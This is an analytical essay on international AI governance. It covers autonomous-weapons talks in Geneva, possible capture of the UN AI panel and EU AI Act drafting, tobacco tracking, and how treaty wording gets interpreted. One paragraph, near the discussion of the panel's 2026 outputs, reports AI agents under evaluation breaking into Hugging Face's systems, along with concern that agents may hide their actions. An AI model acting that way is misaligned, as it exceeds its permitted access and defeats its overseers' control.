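When the members failed to agree on a protocol on cluster munitions, the states that wanted stricter rules were the ones that used the veto. In 2006 the members could not agree to negotiate on these weapons, which scatter many small bomblets. Norway started separate talks, and in 2008 the participants adopted a treaty that banned nearly all cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China stayed out and worked on a weaker protocol under the convention. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. At the 2011 Review Conference about 50 states refused to accept the protocol, arguing that it would legitimise weapons that most of them had already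 banned. They could do without it because they had the stricter 2008 treaty.

### From informal talks to a draft

Members first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in November 2013. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then created a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations and is open to every member.

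In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under one, international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to these weapons. Under another, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The principles are not binding, make no weapon illegal, and mostly restate duties that governments had already accepted. At the Sixth Review Conference in 2021, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but decisions required consensus, and the members agreed only to more expert meetings.

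In 2023, members agreed on the group's next mandate, its first to last three years. The group was to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature", as the chair reminded delegates in a United Nations (2026) transcript. So members had already deferred the question of legal form three years before the Geneva conference deferred it again. According to the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, members asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The group needed the full three years.

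The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a first draft in November 2024 and revised it several times the following year. The draft would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with existing law and regulate the others. Its main standard is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One government could read that as requiring a person to approve each strike, while another could read it as requiring only that an officer choose the area and the type of target before launch. Even so, 42 states announced in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international campaign for a treaty.

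The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as an agreement by 128 countries on a text defining these weapons. Before the adoption, American and Russian delegates had deleted or weakened widely supported provisions. "It was death by a thousand paper cuts," a person familiar with the talks told the Washington Post, as quoted in Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026).

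Procedure was also taking up more of the members' time. Their 2025 annual meeting followed a shortened format and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. A week before the Review Conference, two meetings on existing protocols ended without adopting their agendas. Russia wanted to confine observers to a slot at the end of the day, and to end that slot if any member complained that the observers were being political. Russia's main target was the European Union, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The United States objected to the Russian conditions, so the two governments did not act together on everything.

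### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with two proposals before it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

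Support was broad, though the number of states depends on what counts as support. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist. That number equals about three-quarters of the membership, so they would probably have prevailed under a two-thirds voting rule. A longer-running count, not limited to the conference, lists 130 countries in favour of a treaty. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly to urge the convention's members to start negotiations, but the resolution called only for "an instrument", so a government could support it while hoping for voluntary guidelines.

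The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution, and nine countries abstained. The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023, although that resolution mainly requested a report.

The three best-armed opponents have given overlapping reasons:

- Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It also raised procedural objections at the conference.
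- The United States also considers existing law sufficient, and prefers voluntary norms to new treaty prohibitions.
- Israel argued in earlier sessions that existing law is adequate and that autonomy could help armed forces to apply it more precisely.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. When the delegates reached the mandate, they weakened it step by step. The table is based on Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, which openly favours a treaty.

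| Time | What the expert group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate | A draft protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then one with binding and non-binding elements |
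| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

The "framework protocol" would have been a framework agreement under a convention that was already a framework, and by Løvold's account hardly anyone seemed to know what it meant. Russia reportedly also objected to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", although the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

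The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November. The expert group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding text. The members will decide between the two once the drafting is finished.

The loss of the word "negotiate" from the Geneva mandate may matter less than it seemed to at the time. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the committee produced a binding treaty. But the committee's mandate named a convention as the product, and its members could decide by vote. The Geneva mandate lacks both features, and their absence matters more than the loss of "negotiate".

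### Progress or delay?

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. This description has some merit, since the new mandate covers a whole instrument, while the 2023 mandate covered only elements of one. The military powers also helped write a common definition, which is often one of the hardest things to agree on in a new field.

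If the talks fail, states can reuse the draft text in a separate treaty. When states wrote the 1997 landmine treaty outside the convention, they took much of their definition of an anti-personnel mine from the convention's 1996 rules. Those rules covered mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, and states dropped "primarily" from the new treaty to close a loophole. The members who want a ban on some autonomous weapons could take the September text and restore what the United States and Russia removed.

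The case for calling it delay is stronger, at least if the aim is binding rules. Opponents lose nothing while the talks continue, because no interim limit stops armies from buying and using the weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but in March the expert group's chair said states would realistically miss that deadline, ThePrint reported. The laser ban succeeded partly because few armies had anything to give up, which is no longer true of autonomous weapons. Reports from Ukraine already link these weapons to civilian deaths.

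Several vetoes also remain under the new deadline. The expert group must agree by consensus on a text and on a recommendation about its form, and the members must then adopt the text by consensus. If they adopted a protocol in November 2028, 20 states would still have to accept it. The laser protocol took 33 months from adoption to entry into force, and the 2003 protocol took 36. At that pace, rules on autonomous weapons would begin to apply in the second half of 2031, about 18 years after the members first took up the subject.

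The framework model is not responsible for all of this. The United States and Russia also voted no in the General Assembly, where they had no veto, so the Geneva forum did not create their opposition. The parties to the ozone treaties adopted strict limits under a framework that let a qualified majority tighten them. Majority voting in Geneva would have let the other members start writing a protocol, though Russia could still have refused to join it because each protocol is optional.

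Many states accepted a mandate they disliked, even though they could have vetoed it, because the expert group's old mandate was ending and rejecting the new one would have left the convention with no talks on autonomous weapons. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to turn down any mandate that left the outcome open, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources". The states that refused the weak protocol on cluster munitions in 2011 already had their own treaty, but in 2026 the supporters of binding rules had no alternative ready.

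### Leaving the convention

States could still create a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the existing framework. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, whose negotiations were run by groups of willing states. States could also go through the UN General Assembly, which can convene a conference by majority vote and set its rules, or adopt a treaty text directly. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty directly in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference.

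| Treaty | Route | Time from launch to adoption | Major military powers that have not joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines (1997) | Willing states | 11 months | United States, Russia, China |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | Willing states | 15 months | United States, Russia, China |
| Arms trade (2013) | General Assembly vote after consensus failed | 40 months | United States, Russia |
| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | Conference called by the General Assembly | 6 months | All nuclear-armed states |

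These routes are quick and produce binding rules, but the states whose conduct matters most tend to stay outside. The nuclear ban has not removed any warheads. The landmine treaty has done better: its members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and even the United States, a non-member, used hardly any mines for three decades after 1991. But the treaty has less influence when governments feel threatened. The United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

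A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia and Israel would probably have less effect than the landmine treaty. A banned mine is easy to recognise in a warehouse or a field. A drone that waits for a human order may look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn the first into the second. Outsiders would find it hard to shame a government for using a weapon when they cannot tell whether it was used autonomously. Members could still refuse to buy or export such weapons, and they would have an agreed standard to cite.

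Preparing to leave the convention can also put pressure on the talks inside it. Its members refused to negotiate on cluster munitions in 2006. In November 2007, nine months after Norway launched its separate process, they agreed to do so, with American support. Doing nothing had become less attractive to the military powers because other states were about to write the rules without them. But the negotiations produced only a weak protocol, which the members rejected in 2011. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could apply similar pressure before 2028, for example by announcing a date on which they will begin their own conference if the Geneva talks have not produced a binding text. Russia and the United States might still refuse to sign anything, but they could no longer stop the others by withholding consensus.

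## Who gains influence when the details are negotiated?

Russia and the United States weakened the mandate on autonomous weapons by withholding consensus. Large governments and companies can also influence the details without a veto, because they can pay people for years to attend the meetings, read every draft and suggest wording. This creates a risk of capture, in which the rules shift towards the interests of a well-placed state or industry and away from the agreed purpose.

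### How to tell capture from compromise

A company that lobbies for a rule has not necessarily captured it, and a rule that a company likes may still be a good one. A charge of capture needs evidence on four points:

1. The first agreement had a purpose that its text makes reasonably clear.
2. One actor had better access to the later talks than others with a stake in them.
3. That actor wanted a change, and the rules moved its way.
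4. The change worked against the original purpose, and the actor gave up nothing comparable in return.

Suppose a framework promises independent tests of the most capable AI models. It would be an ordinary compromise if states with large AI companies later asked for fewer tests and, in exchange, paid for testing laboratories in poorer countries. But if the companies meet the drafters privately and the final rules let each company choose its own tester, there is a strong case that the companies captured the negotiations, even if everyone followed the procedure.

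The first point causes the most trouble for framework agreements, because if the original mandate is vague, nobody can show that the later rules departed from it. A vague mandate therefore makes capture harder to prove, and it may also make capture easier. The test also misses proposals that people held back because they expected to lose.

### The UN's AI panel and dialogue

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. In it, they promised to create two AI bodies that an advisory group had recommended, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance would bring governments and others together to discuss policy. The Compact described each body in about a sentence and left the details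 of how they would work to talks that Costa Rica and Spain led from January 2025.

Governments had much better access to these talks than anyone else. The timetable in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists 12 meetings with member states between January and June, and two with companies, campaigners and academics. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reports that each of those two lasted a couple of hours. Outsiders could also send written comments.

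The co-facilitators published several drafts, so anyone can follow how each clause changed. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced the operative paragraphs of the March draft beside its own requests. The digital policy project CADE summarised the May draft in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The General Assembly adopted the final text, resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025.

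| Matter | March draft | Drafts of May to July | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | No mention in the operative paragraphs | Late June: outside the resolution. July: outside both bodies' activities | As in July |
| Choosing members | The Secretary-General picks 20 experts and the Assembly elects 40 advisers | May: an independent committee picks 40 members. June: the Secretary-General proposes 40 and the Assembly appoints them | As in June, with "due consideration" for states' nominees |
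| Conflicts of interest | Candidates must disclose their interests | Early June: the text only encourages disclosure. Late June: they must disclose | They must disclose, and members must keep doing so |
| Funding | A new secretariat and voluntary contributions | June: existing UN resources, and donors must give publicly | As in June |
| Outputs | An annual report, with analysis of "model biases" among other things | An annual report on existing research, "non-prescriptive" from June | As in June |
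| Follow-up | A review of both bodies | A declaration, then a chapter in the review, then a resolution, then a declaration again | Consultations on "common understandings" |

Governments had mostly settled the military clause, seemingly the biggest loss, in the first stage. The early June version of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* correctly describes the Compact as covering only the non-military domain. Later drafts turned this description into a limit on the resolution, and then on everything the two bodies do. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned that the limit could exclude systems with both civilian and military uses. This is a real problem, because the same model can write software for a hospital or an army. But the drafters restated and tightened an exclusion that was already in the Compact, so a charge of capture would have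 to be directed at the Compact.

### Who should choose the scientists?

The choice of members caused an open dispute between states. Tony Oweke, who represented the Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of 134 developing countries, in UN talks on AI, describes the dispute in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose channel for guiding the panel. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Iran went further than most and said that selection "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", as Rahimi-Midani reports.

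The May draft included an appointment committee to try to satisfy both sides. Governments would nominate half of its 20 members, and the Secretary-General would appoint the rest. A new assembly of states, the Plenary on AI, would elect the government-nominated half and discuss the panel's work twice a year. Negotiators dropped both bodies in June. From then on, the plan was for the Secretary-General to recommend all 40 of the panel's experts after an open call, and for the General Assembly to appoint them.

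States' nominations were still in dispute at the end of the negotiations. Under the June drafts, the Secretary-General had to give them due consideration. The UN General Assembly's fourth revision, dated 17 July, dropped this requirement and referred only to candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development. In *Letter from the Co-Facilitators*, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. A further revision followed on 1 August. The UN General Assembly's final *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) restored due consideration for states' nominees and kept the open call and the Secretary-General's list.

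In the same last round, negotiators combined two limits on membership. The late June draft had allowed at most two experts of one nationality, and the July draft at most two from one employer or institution. Together, the limits prevent the United States or China from dominating the panel through its many AI researchers, and prevent any single company from dominating it. Rahimi-Midani objects that the combined limits could exclude some of the best candidates.

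In what looks like a compromise, developing countries thus got part of what they wanted on nominations, and richer countries kept governments from supervising the panel. The clearest losers were the campaigners who had liked the independent committee. Global Partners Digital called the June draft a "clear regression" and asked for a broader role for non-governmental groups, but did not get one.

### Did business get what it asked for?

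The clause on outputs comes closest to showing industry influence. The March draft called for the panel to undertake analysis and identify "model biases" and gaps in countries' capacity. ICC wanted the text to specify that the panel only collects existing knowledge and does no new research, and it proposed deleting the reference to biases. Under the final text, the panel synthesises and analyses existing research, and the reference to biases has been removed.

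But the Compact had already told the panel to draw on existing research, and the March draft described the annual report as a synthesis of research trends. The climate panel also works this way. Governments may therefore have made the change for reasons that had nothing to do with ICC. And ICC failed to get several other things that mattered to it:

- It twice asked for references to intellectual property, but the final text has none, and instead lists open-source software, open data and open AI models as topics for the Dialogue.
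- It wanted the panel's mandate to name the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the national AI safety institutes as sources.
- It wanted the idea of a multidisciplinary panel to include representatives of the private sector.
- It welcomed the small committee of 20 experts, which the next draft abolished.

ICC also had no better formal access than its critics. It may have had informal access, since companies can talk to their own governments between meetings, but those talks would not show up in published drafts. On the available evidence, ICC got some of its requests and lost most of the ones that other groups did not share.

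The rules on conflicts of interest became weaker and then stronger again. The March draft required candidates to disclose their interests, which ICC welcomed. The early June draft only encouraged disclosure, although it widened it to cover "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The UN General Assembly's third revision, three weeks later, made disclosure compulsory but dropped those three adjectives. Oweke writes that governments widely agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies.

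Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not say which conflicts disqualify them, who decides, or whether the public may see the declarations. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 appointed experts have their main job at a large US technology company.

Funding is probably the easier route to influence for companies. The resolution commits no new UN funds to the two bodies and invites donations from states, foundations and the private sector. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reports that the UN office serving both bodies will apparently depend on voluntary funding, some of it from technology firms. Since late June the text has required donors to give publicly, a clear improvement, and Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, call for clear criteria for vetting such money.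 Disclosure lets outsiders see a donation and object to it, but the office would still lose the money if the donor withdrew.

### The bloc that gained most

The clearest shift between drafts favoured developing countries. In early June, the list of topics for the Dialogue included "capacity gaps". According to Global Partners Digital, the G77 and China had said by 17 June that they could not support the draft. A week later, the same item covered access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills. A new paragraph also directed UN agencies towards helping countries build AI capacity.

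This passes the third point of the test, because a bloc asked for a change and got it. It fails the fourth because the Compact aims partly to close digital divides, and help for poorer countries hardly works against that aim. The gain was also modest, because the agencies must act within their existing resources. Rahimi-Midani complains that the resolution recognises the gaps but leaves the solutions to future discussions.

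The bloc did less well on follow-up. It told the Assembly that it wanted a clear outcome from the Dialogue (*Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2025). Under the July draft, governments would have negotiated a declaration on AI governance. In the final text, the chairs of the second Dialogue instead hold consultations "to agree on common understandings" about priorities, which feed into a review of the Compact. Governments can agree on such understandings without settling any contested wording.

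It is hard to say who was responsible for that change. ICC had praised the idea of non-binding outcomes because they would keep the Dialogue out of arguments over text. Global Partners Digital also wanted the Dialogue to avoid outcomes that only states had negotiated. The weaker ending therefore suited both a business lobby and some of its usual opponents, for different reasons.

The resolution leaves a good deal open, although it fixes mandates, dates and reports, and Mishra and Manger admire its unusual level of detail. States could not agree on how the panel should work, so they adopted what Oweke calls "a vague resolution out of political expediency". It contains no procedure for writing the panel's rules. The climate and biodiversity panels each have an assembly of governments that decides such matters, but the AI panel's chairs and vice-chairs must write the rules themselves. This shifts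 influence from governments to a handful of experts, and perhaps to the officials who support them.

### How the two bodies worked in 2026

More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places on the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 candidates by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions and 72 members not voting.

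The United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel. The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote six months earlier, but this time it requested one and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* reports. The American objection would have stopped the appointments under the consensus rule that governs the Geneva weapons talks, but the General Assembly decided by majority vote, so they went ahead without delay. However, the panel has no power over American companies, so the United States also had less reason to fight hard.

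Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, and that this was a potential conflict of interest. The gap in the disclosure rule mattered here. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not contest one name without withholding support from the other 39. Britain's delegate urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements.

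The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July, after about three months of work. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, as saying that science cannot yet guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. If industry had captured the panel, it would probably not have chosen this message.

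In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the definition of AI in the panel's report leaves out the people who design and train the systems. The report adapts earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU, and Salvaggio thinks each revision has made developers less visible. This could matter if treaty drafters copy the definition, because they have to decide who the treaty's duties apply to. But Salvaggio attributes the wording to an attempt at neutrality and gives no evidence that companies asked for it.

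The panel's second publication, a brief issued in September, was harder on a company. It covers an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel worries more that agents trained with today's techniques may develop their own aims and hide their actions.

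A little-noticed clause in the resolution made this possible. It allows the panel to issue "thematic briefs as it deems necessary", so the panel did not have to wait for its next annual report or ask governments for permission. Oweke notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny, but AI changes so quickly that letting experts decide the timing was probably worth the reduced scrutiny. The brief also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which takes the panel close to the limit of its non-military mandate.

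The first full Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares the delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance based on human rights law. The statement of the G77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and those of Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. The theme the delegations shared was access to the technology, and they said little about where states might deal with AI's risks to peace and security.

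The resolution's topics include safe AI, human rights and access, so a focus on access is within the mandate. But it suggests how a broad list can narrow to the item that the largest number of governments care about. The Dialogue may become mainly a forum on development, even though some people hoped it would produce safety rules.

The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. Oweke's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* says the review of the Compact should follow between October 2027 and August 2028. Governments could then give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome, start work on an international legal instrument, or close both bodies. The resolution provides only that the Assembly "may" decide whether the bodies continue, and does not specify what happens if it makes no decision. The current experts' terms end in February 2029.

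### Europe's AI Act: who wrote the code?

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties and fines, so its details matter much more to companies. The Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but leaves the method largely to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act.

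Independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting, and almost 1,000 people and organisations took part. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that these workshops gave the largest companies a structural advantage. Most other participants depended on written comments and large online meetings, where they had little chance to speak.

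The European Commission had announced these workshops openly and justified them by saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers. The Act partly supports this, since it says the EU's AI Office may invite developers to "participate" in drawing up codes, while civil society and academics "may support the process". So the first stage had already created unequal access, which the second stage put into practice.

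The rules became more favorable to the companies on at least one important point. The second draft, of December 2024, required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, of March 2025, moved that risk to a list that companies could consider. The final code, of July 2025, names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but they have much more discretion over the result.

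The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so the shorter list departed from part of the original purpose. The change may also have a technical explanation, since discrimination often depends on how an employer or bank uses a model, which the developer may not control. The shorter list also kept the dangers that safety researchers worry about most. And the companies did not get everything they wanted, because the code still expects outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, with some exceptions.

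The companies disputed that the code favoured them. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. Companies have an interest in describing any rule as harsh, so these complaints are weak evidence. Meta's refusal is somewhat better evidence, since it meant giving up the simpler route to compliance.

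### Late standards and postponed duties

The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, depend on technical standards. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal duty. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the committee responsible for the standards and found that 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies and 9 percent came from civil society.

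The committee missed its deadline, but the legal duties were still due to start in August 2026. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. Four months later, the Commission proposed a postponement and gave the missing standards as a main reason. An amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

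The default rule did not hold in this case. As many advocates of deferral recommend, the Act's drafters had given the duties a fixed start date that did not depend on finishing the details. But companies could plausibly argue that they could not comply without standards, and the legislators who had set the date could change it. A treaty's default is harder to amend than an EU law's, though a conference that can relax a rule by majority vote might face the same pressure to do so.

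Industry employees held many of the seats on a committee whose delay helped industry. That is suspicious, but it does not show that they slowed the work on purpose. Standards committees rely on volunteers and seek consensus, and nobody had written standards for such a wide range of AI systems before, so the work could have been slow anyway. The postponement also hurt firms that had already paid to prepare for 2026. On the four-point test, companies' access and a result that many of them wanted are both well documented, but evidence that they used their access to get that result is missing.

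### Tobacco: controlling the tracking system

That evidence exists for tobacco. The 2012 protocol on illicit trade requires its members to set up a tracking system so that officials can trace a smuggled pack to its source. The large cigarette companies had an unusual interest in how the system worked, because investigators had linked several of them to smuggling of their own products.

*Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* (Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell, 2018) uses leaked company documents to trace what happened. Philip Morris International had developed Codentify, a system that prints a code on every pack. In 2010 it licensed the system free to its three main international competitors, and the four companies agreed to promote it to governments. They did so through an association they set up in Switzerland and through organisations that looked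 independent. In 2016 they transferred Codentify to a separate company, Inexto. Its supporters could then present it as independent of the industry, but Gilmore and colleagues found that the links had continued.

Codentify's weakness was that the manufacturers' own production lines generated the codes. A company could make extra packs without recording them, or use a code twice, and officials would have trouble finding out. Early nuclear inspectors were similarly limited in what they could detect.

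What the companies attempted fits the second, third and fourth points of the test fairly well. They had technical knowledge and money that most health ministries lacked, they sought control of the system, and that control would have defeated its purpose. They had limited success partly because the protocol was so clear on the first point. It states that a government's duties "shall not be performed by or delegated to the tobacco industry", and it limits officials' dealings with the industry to what is strictly necessary. Opponents of Codentify could cite those words in every country where the companies promoted it.

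A clear ban on delegation still left room for argument over what counts as delegation. In the EU's tobacco tracking system, which began in 2019, governments appoint the bodies that issue the codes, but each manufacturer contracts with the firm that stores its data, subject to the Commission's approval. Health campaigners thought this was too close to self-regulation. The Commission replied that its approval, outside audits and rules on financial independence would ensure that the storage firms acted honestly.

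### The people who would otherwise be absent

Lobbying would probably not decrease if negotiators tried to avoid these risks by settling every detail before signing. Companies would instead lobby over the rules during the first negotiation, when diplomats are also bargaining over everything else. A separate second stage at least produces drafts on a narrow subject, which critics can compare line by line. Without the successive UN drafts, hardly anyone would have noticed that disclosure was voluntary for three weeks.

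When the details are negotiated, people who have little influence over a summit declaration can also comment on the draft text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) sent recommendations on the panel's mandate and revised them after seeing the March draft. The CCIA (2025), which represents large computer and internet companies, commented on the same draft. So did the civil society signatories of the *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), two days after the second meeting for outsiders. None of them had a vote, and Mishra and Manger judge that civil society's role was limited.

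Smaller states did rather well. Costa Rica helped write every UN draft, Kenya negotiated for the G77 over eight months, and El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue. A small country can rarely gain leverage by threatening to leave an AI agreement, since the agreement would work almost as well without it. But it can still shape the wording by joining a bloc such as the 134-member G77, particularly where a majority vote decides. That advantage would shrink in talks limited to the few states with the most computing capacity.

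But some countries can participate more easily than others. A delegation with two people covering all of the UN's economic business cannot prepare for 12 meetings as thoroughly as one with a team for AI. Panel members also receive no pay, and AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* warns that this may make it harder to recruit experts from poorer countries. These differences matter more when the second stage is longer and more technical.

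Companies also have knowledge that the rule-writers need. ICC points out that many advances in AI come from the private sector, and this is especially true of frontier models. AI regulators would probably write worse rules if they refused to talk to developers. For example, a regulator who has never seen how a company splits a training run between data centres may write a rule that is easy to evade. Tobacco is a poor model here, because health officials could design a tracking system without much help from cigarette makers.

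Negotiators can use developers' knowledge without letting developers draft the text. A company can explain how it measures computation in a recorded session and answer questions from rival experts, while others choose the threshold. The EU's workshops were harder to defend because companies gave evidence, argued for their preferred rules and met the chairs separately, all in the same process.

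## What does vague wording do after a treaty is signed?

Most of the vague wording in treaties, such as "appropriate measures", is never renegotiated. Ministries, legislatures and courts give it meaning by applying it, and other governments do so by objecting or staying silent. International law has rules for interpreting such wording, but under most treaties nobody can impose an interpretation on a state that disagrees.

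### How lawyers read a vague clause

Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, interpreters read the words in good faith, give them their ordinary meaning in context, and consider the treaty's object and purpose. They must also take account of later agreements among the parties about its meaning, later practice that shows such an agreement, and other relevant rules of international law. Article 32 lets them consult the negotiating records to confirm a reading, or to settle the meaning if Article 31 leaves it obscure or produces an absurd result.

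The vague version of the invented clause on training runs requires a government to take "appropriate measures" to ensure that developers train potentially dangerous models safely. The ordinary meaning of "ensure" rules out doing nothing. If the preamble mentions catastrophic accidents, a law that deals only with copyright will not count. If, within five years, every party required a licence for runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations and said that the treaty demanded it, a party that then abolished its licences would struggle to call its remaining measures appropriate. If only half of the parties had introduced licences, their practice would be much weaker evidence of what the clause requires. And if the records showed that negotiators had rejected a licensing rule, a reluctant government could cite them.

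A treaty's words can come to cover things that nobody had in mind when it was signed. An 1858 treaty lets Costa Rica use the San Juan River for purposes of commerce, and in 2009 the International Court of Justice ruled that this includes carrying tourists. The Court reasoned that states that use a general term in a treaty of unlimited duration should expect its meaning to evolve. For the same reason, the term "AI system" in such a treaty would probably cover future designs.

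But a majority usually cannot tighten a vague word for a state that keeps objecting. In its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling in the Antarctic, the Court declined to treat some resolutions of the whaling commission as agreement on what the whaling convention means, because Japan had not supported them. (Japan lost the case on other grounds.)

### A duty to negotiate, with nobody to enforce it

The Court can rule on a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and many states do not. Without a ruling, each government interprets its own duties, and the others can protest, retaliate or leave the treaty.

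Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament and on an early end to the arms race. During drafting in the 1960s, several non-aligned governments wanted the article to list specific steps, such as a complete test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union would accept only a duty to negotiate, so the article names no measure, date or body.

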